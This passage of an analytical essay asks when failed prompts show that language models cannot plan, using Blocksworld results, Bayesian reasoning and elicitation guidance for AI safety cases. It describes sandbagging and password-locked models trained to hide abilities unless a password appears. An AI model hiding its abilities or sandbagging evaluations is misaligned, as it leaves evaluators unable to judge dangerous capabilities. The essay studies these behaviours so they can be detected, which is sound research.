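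There are other reasons for caution. In one printed training example, the recommended plan is to stack A on B and then pick up B, which is illegal because A is on top of B. Verma and colleagues also don't explain how they applied their custom training method to GPT-4, whose weights were not public, so the Llama results are easier to interpret than the GPT-4 results.

### What would change someone's mind?

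The June 2024 LessWrong post that complained about the disguised wording handled uncertainty unusually well. Its author wasn't sure whether language models could reason in unfamiliar situations, and called the next generation of models an important test. The author wrote that Kambhampati's argument would be stronger if GPT-5 showed little improvement on problems like these.

The author also gave probabilities, including a 75 percent chance that models would keep improving at Blocksworld and at ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as they grew larger, and a 65 percent chance that the current design, with supporting software, would eventually be able to do original AI research. After o1-preview's results came out, the author added a note at the top of the post, calling the results a reason to "update us significantly" toward thinking that language models can reason generally and linking to revised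 estimates.

Some of the ARC forecasts set a clear threshold for success, solving 85 percent of the puzzles, but the Blocksworld forecast had no such threshold. It was also about larger models, while o1's improvement seems to have come mostly from a new kind of training. Even so, the author said in advance which evidence would matter and changed position when it arrived.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a later post, takes the opposite approach. Its author asked five models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to solve a small sliding puzzle with three empty spaces. All five made illegal moves. When the author began instead by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the shortest solution, 15 moves.

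The author considered this and other failures strong evidence that current methods would not lead to human-level AI without a breakthrough. But if a future model solved every task in the post, the author wrote, it would "not update my position at all", because companies could easily train their models on the published tasks. Success would then provide no evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar ones.

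This is reasonable for the exact tasks in the post but not for sliding puzzles in general. If *H* is the claim that models can't handle unfamiliar problems, the probability of *H* before a test is an average of its probabilities after each possible result:

P(*H*) = P(*H* | failure) × P(failure) + P(*H* | success) × P(success)

If failure would make *H* more likely, success on the same test must make it less likely. Success can be weaker evidence once the tasks are published, so a later test should use new ones. Cheng and Ling's study of sliding puzzles used new boards, and three models solved all 320 on every attempt without tools. Training on the one board in the post could not explain that result, though training on many other sliding puzzles might.

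## When is a failed search for a prompt evidence that the ability is absent?

A failed search for a prompt can be good evidence, but not proof, that a model lacks an ability. The evidence is stronger if the attempts were likely to reveal the ability had the model had it, and if they couldn't all have failed for the same reason. GPT-4's failures on disguised Blocksworld make a strong planning ability less likely, but the attempts had too much in common to rule it out.

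### One success against many failures

Anyone who says that GPT-4 can solve the disguised problems with the right prompt is saying that such a prompt exists, and a single example would prove it. Anyone who says that GPT-4 can't is talking about every possible prompt, including those nobody has written. If W(*p*) means that prompt *p* works, the two claims are

∃*p* W(*p*) and ∀*p* ¬W(*p*)

or "some prompt works" and "every prompt fails".

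Nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test.

For any single problem, some prompt trivially works, because it can include the finished plan with an instruction to copy it. The interesting claim is that one prompt works for most problems of a kind, including problems its author never saw.

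It also matters how often the prompt works. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems into those a model has practically no chance of solving, those it solves reliably, and those in between, where success is partly luck. GPT-4 solved 1 of 600 disguised problems without an example, which is too few to count as an ability. To show that the ability is present, a prompt must work reliably, and establishing that takes many solved problems.

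### How failures change the probability

Failed attempts can still make an ability less likely. Suppose that a model either has an ability or lacks it completely, and that each attempt has a chance *r* of revealing the ability if it exists. After *n* independent failures, Bayes' theorem gives

P(ability | *n* failures) = P(ability) × (1 − *r*)ⁿ / [P(ability) × (1 − *r*)ⁿ + 1 − P(ability)]

where P(ability) on the right is the probability before anyone tried. Let that be 0.5 and let *r* be 0.3. The chance that ten attempts would all miss a real ability is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so ten failures lower the probability to 0.028 / 1.028, or about 0.03.

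The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Ten prompts might be small variations on one idea. If they amount to only two independent attempts, ten failures reduce the probability that the ability is present only to 0.49 / 1.49, or about 0.33.

Put another way, the prompts might all lack the same thing, something the model needs in order to show the ability. In the last column of the table, the chance of this is one in five.

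| Failed attempts | Probability of the ability, independent attempts | Probability of the ability, possible shared omission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.17 |

If all the attempts might share an omission, the probability that the model has the ability never drops below one in six, however many attempts fail. After 20 failures, another 80 of the same kind barely change it. A single failed attempt that avoids the omission, with the same 0.3 chance of success, would lower it from 0.17 to 0.12, so varying the attempts matters more than increasing their number.

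Sel and colleagues report a good example from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Sampling ten chains of thought and taking the most common answer solved 9 percent of the puzzles, while a prompt whose examples included dead ends and backtracking solved 71 percent. The prompt for all ten chains of thought contained examples that went straight to the answer, so sampling ten more would probably not have helped much.

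The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of revealing the ability, ten independent failures would leave the probability that the model has it at 0.37. Some philosophers reserve "objective evidence" for cases where the probabilities are objective. By that standard, failed prompts usually give people a reason to doubt an ability but not objective evidence that it is absent.

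### Zero out of 600

Repeated failures support a much more precise conclusion about the prompt researchers tested than about prompts they didn't try. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 problems disguised with random strings, in English and without an example, it solved none of 600. If its true success rate on such problems were *q*, the chance of 600 failures would be (1 − *q*)⁶⁰⁰. This chance is below 5 percent when *q* is above about 0.5 percent, so we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate was at most about 0.5 percent.

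The limit applies only to new problems of the same kind given with that prompt. With one solved example added to the prompt, GPT-4 solved 12 of the 600 problems, or 2 percent, which is four times the limit. The earlier calculation was still correct, because it didn't cover other prompts.

Researchers could get a similar limit for prompts if they could draw them at random. If about 300 random prompts all failed, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of prompts work. But there is no obvious population of prompts to draw from. People write the prompts they think of, and people who have read the same papers tend to think of similar ones. And even if only one prompt in a thousand worked, it would still be true that some prompt works.

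### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Philosophers of science have discussed the same problem with fossils. Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, uses probabilities to ask how finding, or failing to find, fossils of intermediate forms bears on common ancestry. In terms of probability, the saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule. If finding a fossil would support a hypothesis, then searching and not finding one must count against it, though perhaps only slightly, as when a geologist has searched for just an afternoon.

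Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts when one would strongly expect to find evidence. Scientists who study the distant past often draw conclusions from missing evidence that they had little hope of finding. The objection to that version of the view is fair, but it doesn't affect the calculation above. With *r* at 0.3, no single attempt was likely to succeed, yet every failure lowered the probability that the ability was present, as it does whenever success is more likely with the ability than without it.

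Brewer thinks appeals to missing evidence are justified because they help scientists investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect a theory with what people expect to see. This fits the research on GPT-4 fairly well. The failures led people to ask whether GPT-4 had lost track of the state, misread the vocabulary or lacked room to reason. Researchers can test each of these assumptions separately, so the failures were useful even where they didn't show that the ability was missing.

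### GPT-4's plateau near 10 percent

GPT-4 scored about the same on the disguised problems with three methods. It solved 9 percent with chain of thought and 10 percent when the prompt explained how to translate the problem back into blocks. With feedback from a validator, it solved 5 of 50 problems it had already failed.

The results agree less closely than they seem to. Five successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 22 percent, and the rate on an ordinary sample would be somewhat higher because this sample contained only earlier failures. Still, no method came close to solving half the problems.

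One explanation is that GPT-4 had reached a real ceiling. Each method dealt with a different obstacle. One gave the model space for notes, another told it what the words meant, and the third pointed out its mistakes. If any of these obstacles had been hiding a strong ability, removing it should have raised the score a lot.

The feedback result is the best evidence of a limit on GPT-4's ability, because the same method had worked on plain Blocksworld, where GPT-4 recovered 41 of 50 failed problems. Feedback can evidently bring out an ability that GPT-4 has. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that even with feedback, GPT-4 can't do well unless it can pick up common-sense patterns in the domain. Chain of thought had barely changed GPT-4's score even on the plain problems, so its failure on the disguised ones is weaker evidence that GPT-4 lacks the ability.

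The other explanation is that none of the three methods showed GPT-4 how to choose its next action or what to do at a dead end. The feedback experiment started from an example that listed only actions, and the translation prompt from Valmeekam and colleagues may also have asked only for actions. If so, only chain of thought gave GPT-4 a clear chance to reason in writing.

GPT-4 also seemed to have reached its limit on plain Blocksworld, scoring about 35 percent with each of three different prompts, but AoT+ later raised its score to 82 percent.

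This comparison is limited because most of AoT+'s gain came from restating where the blocks were, and the chain-of-thought prompt for the disguised problems already had GPT-4 write out the state before and after each action. GPT-4 still treated a false precondition as true. So if the three methods all left out the same important thing, it was probably a way to choose actions, and a prompt that supplies one does part of the planning for the model.

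Even if the three failures were independent, they would not settle the question. With *r* at 0.3, they would lower a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.26, 0.9 to 0.76, and 0.1 to 0.04. Two researchers could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about GPT-4 because they started with different expectations.

The case for a ceiling is stronger for prompts that leave the choice of actions to GPT-4. Apparently nobody has published a test of prompts that demonstrate a method in the disguised vocabulary, so there is very little evidence about them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38 percent, so 10 percent wasn't a ceiling for standard models in general, but Gemini is a different model and its test used a slightly easier disguise.

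### What does it mean to have an ability?

So far we have treated an ability as something hidden that a good test can uncover. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defends this view with examples from psychology. For instance, babies know something about gravity, even though they drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. When they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. They may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

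Millière and Rathkopf apply the same distinction between competence and performance to language models. The distinction is a reason to look for anything in a test that might hide an ability, but it doesn't mean that every failure is superficial. Firestone gives two examples of failures that probably reflect a real lack of ability.

In the 1970s, researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language, to test whether chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they can't make the sounds. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

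In the other example, nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine did about as well as guessing. People learned one version of the task from six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The test format is unlikely to explain this failure, because the networks had the same two possible answers as people and easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes touched.

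Firestone accepts that some other test might reveal the missing ability in either case, but thinks far fewer superficial explanations remain. Failed prompts should also be judged by how many explanations they rule out, so a hundred prompts that all rule out the same one add little. By this standard, the evidence against GPT-4 is weaker than the evidence against the image networks, because nobody tested it on the disguised problems with both short, neutral names and plenty of room to reason.

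Another of Firestone's examples stretches the idea of a hidden ability too far. Many image-recognition networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture. After training on pictures in which texture was no help, they relied on shape. Firestone concludes that such networks were capable of using shape but hadn't needed to. But training changes a network, so the result shows that networks of that design can learn to use shape, not that the original ones could already do so. The slogan "LLMs can't plan" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that existing models can't plan or that models of their design can't learn to.

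### Did the model attempt the task?

Another tradition in philosophy holds, roughly, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Some philosophers have adapted this idea to language models. They hold that a model has an ability if, under some conditions, such as a certain prompt and sampling method, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task.

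The account doesn't require a model to have intentions, because researchers can test for an attempt by changing the input. If the model is attempting the task, its answer should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. Suppose a prompt contains a finished plan for moving blocks and the model repeats it. If the researcher rearranges the blocks and gets the same plan, the model was copying, and its earlier success is no evidence that it can plan.

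On this account, the argument that GPT-4 was only matching patterns in Blocksworld weakens the argument that it was unable to plan. Mystery Blocksworld changes the names but not the planning problem, so the sharp drop in GPT-4's performance suggests that many of its answers to the original version weren't really attempts to plan. That fits Valmeekam and colleagues' view that it was matching patterns. But many of its answers to the renamed version probably weren't attempts to plan either, so those failures aren't evidence that it would have failed if it had tried.

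Gemini 1.5 Pro's blocked answers are no evidence about whether it can plan, and GPT-3.5's usual reply that no solution existed is weak evidence at best.

Failures are most useful as evidence of inability when the model visibly works on the problem and gets it wrong. GPT-4's chain-of-thought answers come closest to this because they show its reasoning at each step. A large sample of them would be better evidence than another 600 lists of actions without reasoning.

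On this account, fine-tuning a model produces a new model, so success afterwards can only be indirect evidence that the original had the ability. If a small amount of training is enough, the original probably already had most of what the task requires. Llama-3-8B's improvement after brief training with PDDL-Instruct may be an example, provided that the training didn't include the disguised problems.

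### Whose ability does an expert's prompt reveal?

Suppose someone had found a prompt that raised GPT-4's score on the disguised problems to 80 percent, but only an expert in planning could have written it. This would prove that GPT-4 can solve the problems with that prompt. Whether the result reflects the model's own ability would depend on what the expert put in the prompt.

A prompt that was hard to find can still show that GPT-4 can plan, depending on what the prompt supplies. If the expert discovered that GPT-4 does much better when it writes one fact per line, the prompt has removed an obstacle, and GPT-4 is still doing the planning. If the prompt tells GPT-4 to take every stack apart and rebuild from the bottom, the expert has already made the main decision. GPT-4 has then shown that it can follow a method for stacking blocks, which is a real ability but a lesser one than devising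 the method.

Researchers can often measure how much an expert's hunches contribute to a prompt by removing them. The prompt that solved 71 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles contained human hunches about which steps to try. When Sel and colleagues replaced the hunches with random steps that eventually led to the correct solution, the score was 70 percent. On crossword puzzles, the score rose slightly, from 52 to 54 percent. The model evidently didn't need the hunches, though it may have needed the correct endings.

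One can also test the prompt on other problems, as Stechly and colleagues did by adding more blocks. A prompt that works only on problems close to its own examples has probably supplied much of the solution, while the model has contributed more if the prompt also works on quite different problems.

A model can also have an ability that hardly anyone can use. If only one expert knows the right prompt, other people can't rely on the model to plan for them. But anyone assessing the most the model could do, for instance because the ability is dangerous, still has to count that ability.

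### Can anyone refute a claim of ability?

If an untried prompt is always an acceptable excuse, no failure can refute a claim of ability. Someone could insist that GPT-3 plans perfectly and blame every bad result on the prompt. Stechly and colleagues make a version of this objection when they complain that people judge prompt engineers' competence mainly by whether the model succeeds.

The objection is correct that no finite number of failures can refute the bare claim that some prompt works, just as no number of black ravens can refute the claim that a white one exists.

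The best reply is that nobody has to believe a claim just because it hasn't been refuted. In the first example above, ten independent failures left the claim with a probability of 3 percent. A defender who says those failures made no difference has to assume that *r* was zero, meaning the ability had no chance of appearing in any of the tests. That may be reasonable for one badly designed test. But if the defender assumes this about every test, past and future, the supposed ability doesn't change what anyone should expect the model to do.

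The defender can also make the claim testable, for example by saying that some prompt of under 2,000 words that doesn't include a method for choosing actions would get GPT-4 to solve at least half of the disguised problems. This still covers an enormous number of prompts, but it is clear what kind of search would count against it. If several skilled groups tried different ideas and all failed, few people would have much reason to keep believing it. The limits also rule out trivial successes, such as a prompt that contains the answers.

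Critics who claim that no prompt works also have to say what kind of prompt they would accept. A single successful prompt can refute their claim only if they have done so. If they credit every success to the person who wrote the prompt, their claim is as impossible to refute as the one they object to.

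## How much documented effort should a claim of inability require?

Broader claims of inability require more documented effort. To say that GPT-4 fails with a certain prompt, researchers only have to report the test accurately. To say that it can't solve the problems at all, they should also have tried varied prompts, repeated sampling and fine-tuning, with some of the attempts made by someone who hoped for success. The planning studies supported the first kind of claim well, but they did too little on the disguised problems to support the second.

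AI safety evaluators face the same question with more at stake, because they sometimes have to argue that a model can't do something dangerous. Underestimating a model in planning research makes a paper wrong, but in a safety evaluation it may lead a company to release a model that can help people attack computer systems.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. One way to make the case is an inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, wrote that developers were relying mainly on arguments of this kind. ("Scheming" means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend.)

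Evaluators usually support an inability argument by testing the system. They list the abilities that could lead to harm, choose tasks that measure them, estimate how likely the system is to succeed at each task, and combine the estimates. Balesni and colleagues identify four assumptions behind this procedure:

- The list includes every ability that could lead to the harm.
- The tasks cover every ability on the list, or failure on the existing tasks reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
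- The tasks are realistic enough that test results predict what the system will do in use.
- The elicitation brings out performance close to the best the system can manage, or the evaluators know how to estimate that ceiling from their results.

The claim that language models can't plan depends heavily on the second and fourth assumptions. The early tests mostly used blocks and packages, but a model can be strong in one domain and weak in another, so failure in Blocksworld is a poor guide to planning in general. GPT-5 did much better on problems about making sandwiches than on ones about exploring a planet.

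To meet the fourth assumption, Balesni and colleagues recommend the best available scaffolding, repeated rounds of finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct examples whenever possible. They acknowledge that fixed rules for sufficient elicitation are hard to write because the techniques keep improving.

A model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Fine-tuning is the main proposed remedy, since a model that has learned to give good answers on very similar tasks should have trouble hiding its ability on the test. But the training examples must come from a source at least as capable as the model, and they must suit the way the model works best. If a model is much better at solving physics problems by writing a simulation than by deriving an exact answer, training it only on derivations could hide its ability.

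Sandbagging probably doesn't explain the Blocksworld results, but unsuitable training examples may have affected them. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on finished plans without any reasoning. If GPT-3 could have planned better by writing out the positions of the blocks, as GPT-4 later did, this training taught it a worse method.

### What should evaluators try?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a detailed elicitation procedure (METR, 2024). Evaluators start by giving the model suitable tools, room to reason and basic training in following instructions. They then study its failures on a set of practice tasks and sort them into three types. The planning examples in the table are not METR's.

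| Type of failure | Meaning | What evaluators should do | Example from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | easy to fix and unrelated to ability | fix it, even during the final test | a safety filter blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to disguised problems |
| Real | no obvious fix | try to fix it on the practice tasks, then count any that remain | GPT-4 treated a false precondition as true |
| Tradeoff | easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may cause trouble elsewhere | fix it, or work on it in practice and count any that remain | Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reasoned until it reached its output limit |

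METR also gives a rule for when evaluators can stop and run the final test. They must first fix every spurious failure on the practice tasks. They must also deal with all the other major types of failure, or deal with the five most important and find that new types keep appearing. After the final test, they explain why each attempt failed, and an outside reviewer can check the explanations against the transcripts.

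These categories help with the dispute over whether the prompt's writer is doing the planning for the model. METR counts a failure as spurious if the same fix works for nearly every kind of task, and as real if the model needs a hint specific to one task. By this standard, GPT-4's need for a block-stacking method was a real limitation, as Stechly and colleagues argued. GPT-4's trouble keeping track of the blocks is harder to classify. Prompts that restated the positions helped in both Blocksworld and Logistics, which suggests a general fix, but METR lists difficulty using earlier information among the real failures.

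In METR's procedure, a low success rate on relatively easy tasks is a warning sign that the elicitation may be at fault. GPT-4's early results on plain Blocksworld fit this description, and AoT+ later showed that the elicitation was at fault.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. Sel and colleagues in effect succeeded in doing this for GPT-4 on plain Blocksworld. The declaration would have held up better on the disguised problems, because no published prompting method seems to have helped GPT-4 much on them.

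METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. In the example protocol published alongside them, METR (2024) suggests that the elicitation advice could help with any test of a model's capabilities. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, directs readers to METR's protocol for tests of AI agents.

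The advice to give the model a command line doesn't suit research on planning. METR provides one because a person misusing the model would have one too. But a model with a command line could write a search program or run an existing planner. That would show what the model can achieve with software, whereas the Arizona State group wanted to know whether it could plan by itself.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2025, describes a checklist for researchers. They should set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of the training data. They should also fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. The institute's researchers report failed experiments as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute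 calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats advice on the more creative side as provisional.

### Models with a known hidden ability

When elicitation fails, evaluators usually can't tell whether the ability was missing or the search was poor. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For each problem *x*, the training data therefore had two kinds of pairs:

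(*x*, weak answer) and (password + *x* + password, strong answer)

Without the password, an ordinary prompt gets only the weak performance. The researchers know how well the model can do, so they can measure how much of the hidden performance a method recovers without the password.

Most of the locked models had 7 billion parameters, and for code, mathematics and code criticism they imitated a 1-billion-parameter model when locked. The researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning. In one, they trained the model on good answers, which they call demonstrations. In the other, they used no demonstrations and rewarded the model when its own answers were correct.

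| Task | With good demonstrations | With rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | recovered nearly all the hidden performance | recovered most |
| Competition mathematics | recovered nearly all | did much worse |
| Explaining errors in code | improved, but fell well short | recovered most |
| Multiple-choice questions | recovered nearly all, but needed a few hundred demonstrations | – |

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked performance in other subjects, usually even when each subject had its own password.

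Fine-tuning on demonstrations fell short when the model couldn't imitate them well, which probably explains the result on code errors. It also fell short when the demonstrations were poor. Models fine-tuned on Llama 7B's answers, which were often wrong, did better than Llama 7B but worse than they could with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude model in its safety tests, so those tests may have underestimated Claude 3.

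Reward-based training failed for a different reason. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds, but the locked model was so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a good solution to learn from. When the researchers instead locked a model to produce random text, reward-based training recovered none of its ability.

These results can't settle how prompting compares with fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of clever prompts, because they made no special effort to make the models resist such prompts. Their definition of an ability does, however, limit which prompts count. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt that supplies the ability itself isn't reasonable. In a test of translating French words, for example, the prompt can ask the model to act as a professional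 translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. Giving a model a complete method for stacking blocks is closer to giving it the dictionary.

If GPT-4 had a strong planning ability hidden in the same way, a few good demonstrations should have brought it out. The Arizona State group never tried this with GPT-4. Its fine-tuned GPT-3 failed most of the plain problems, which is some evidence that GPT-3 had no strong hidden ability. However, the bare plans used for fine-tuning may have been poor demonstrations.

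A real model's hidden ability could also be harder to recover than one behind a password. Most of the experiments trained a model to do a task well and then taught it to hide the skill, so the skill was easy to recover. To test whether this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues built small models that learned the skill and the password together from the start. The researchers eventually unlocked these models too, but needed two to four times as much data.

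### How much room to leave for improvement

Even a thorough search covers only the methods available at the time. METR (2024) therefore suggests adding a safety margin for improvements that might come later, from the developer or from someone who steals the model. To estimate the size of these improvements, METR built agents on different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and compared them on moderately easy tasks. The AI Security Institute estimates that elicitation could improve performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would.

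The planning results show how hard it is to choose the margin. Valmeekam and colleagues recorded about 35 percent for GPT-4 on plain Blocksworld, and AoT+ later reached 82 percent, so the margin would have needed to be 47 percentage points. On disguised problems, years of prompting had changed GPT-4's score by only about 10 points, which would have suggested a small margin.

Then OpenAI released o1-preview. The Arizona State group thought it was probably GPT-4o with further training, which is the kind of improvement METR's margin is supposed to cover. Nobody could have predicted o1-preview's success on the disguised problems from the gains earlier prompts produced. A claim of inability therefore needs evidence about training as well as prompts, but only if it extends beyond one model on one date to the future.

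### Old models and broad conclusions

Researchers often test models that are already out of date and then draw conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often this happens. From 112,303 search results, they identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education, coding, science and other fields between 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract the details and checked part of its work against human judgments.

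To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best model available when the tests took place. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap depends on a guess about dates. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was usually 180 days before publication. If the real delay was a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a usable test date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, but their figure doesn't depend on guessed dates. The audit still shows clearly that the typical paper tests a model behind the best one available.

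The reporting problems are easier to establish:

- An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.
- Only 18.4 percent of the full texts give the date of testing.
- Of 524 full texts on models that can reason before answering, 21.2 percent state whether reasoning was on.
- Only 5.6 percent of the full texts on models that can use tools state whether the model had any.

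Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference in model age between papers that report failures and papers that report successes, so outdated models are a problem for positive results too. They caution that using an older model doesn't make a paper wrong, because a newer model might give the same result.

Small weaknesses in a test can compound into a large one. If nine weaknesses each let a model show 95 percent of what it could otherwise do, and their effects multiply, the model shows 0.95⁹, or 63 percent, of its ability. At 90 percent each, it shows 39 percent. Gringras and Salahshoor apply the same idea to a programming benchmark and estimate that nine downgrades would reduce a score from 80.8 to 9.9 percent. Their example is only a rough illustration, because they estimated six steps indirectly and the other three also switch to an older model.

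They propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, with items in four groups:

1. The exact model, how the researchers accessed it, and when.
2. Why they chose that version over others in the same family, what level of AI the paper claims to represent, and what they compared the model with.
3. Whether reasoning was on and how much the model could do, along with its tools, scaffold and prompts.
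4. The sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject without review any paper that doesn't name the exact model, claims to represent a level of AI that the model doesn't match, or doesn't say whether reasoning was on. They estimate that the missing details would take about two sentences.

The checklist would make it much easier to see what a result covers, but it can't ensure that researchers tried hard. A paper could satisfy every item by accurately describing one bad prompt and limiting its conclusion to that prompt. A broader claim also requires the kind of effort that METR and Balesni et al. describe.

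### Scoring the planning research

Together, these sources suggest seven requirements for a claim that a model can't do something. The table applies them to the research on standard models, including studies from 2025.

| Requirement | Plain Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | Strong: GPT-4 in 2023 and ten models from four companies in 2024 | Strong: the same models, except that a filter blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro |
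| Varied methods | Strong: notation, examples, written reasoning, search and self-criticism | Partial: several methods for GPT-4, but only two simple prompts for most newer models |
| Fine-tuning | Partial: one attempt with GPT-3, then a much larger one with Gemini 1.0 S | Weak: apparently none before 2025, and the training data for that attempt are unclear |
| Repeated sampling | Partial: up to 25 attempts at 100 problems, only with GPT-4 | Partial: the same |
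| Attempts by people who wanted success | Strong: AoT+ reached 82 percent with GPT-4 | Partial: Google DeepMind reached 38 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but nobody repeated this with GPT-4 |
| Faults fixed and failures explained | Partial: unreadable answers counted as failures | Weak: blocked answers, and a contradictory rule in a printed prompt |
| A dated and bounded claim | Mixed: precise results, but a slogan about all language models | Mixed: the same |

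The Arizona State group did best at keeping up with new models, including o1-preview, whose results weakened the group's case. The typical paper in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit was much further behind the newest models. The group also published its prompts and sample answers, which readers can use to find faults and design better tests.

On plain Blocksworld, the research community did what METR recommends, though without coordinating. One group reported failures, other groups tried to overcome them, and the scores rose. By 2025, there was good reason to reject the claim that standard models couldn't solve these problems, and anyone could see which prompts had raised the scores.

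The disguised problems received much less of this effort, although the argument that models were only retrieving depended mostly on them. Fine-tuning was the most serious omission. Llama-3-8B's later success with PDDL-Instruct suggests that fine-tuning could have changed the results, unless the training included the disguised problems.

The 2023 studies shouldn't be faulted for not following guidance that METR and Greenblatt and colleagues published in 2024. Outside researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 freely, because its weights weren't public. But these limits are reasons to make a narrower claim. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues could have written that none of nine standard models solved even 5 percent of the disguised problems with either of two prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. Their tests supported that claim, and results from later models couldn't make it false.
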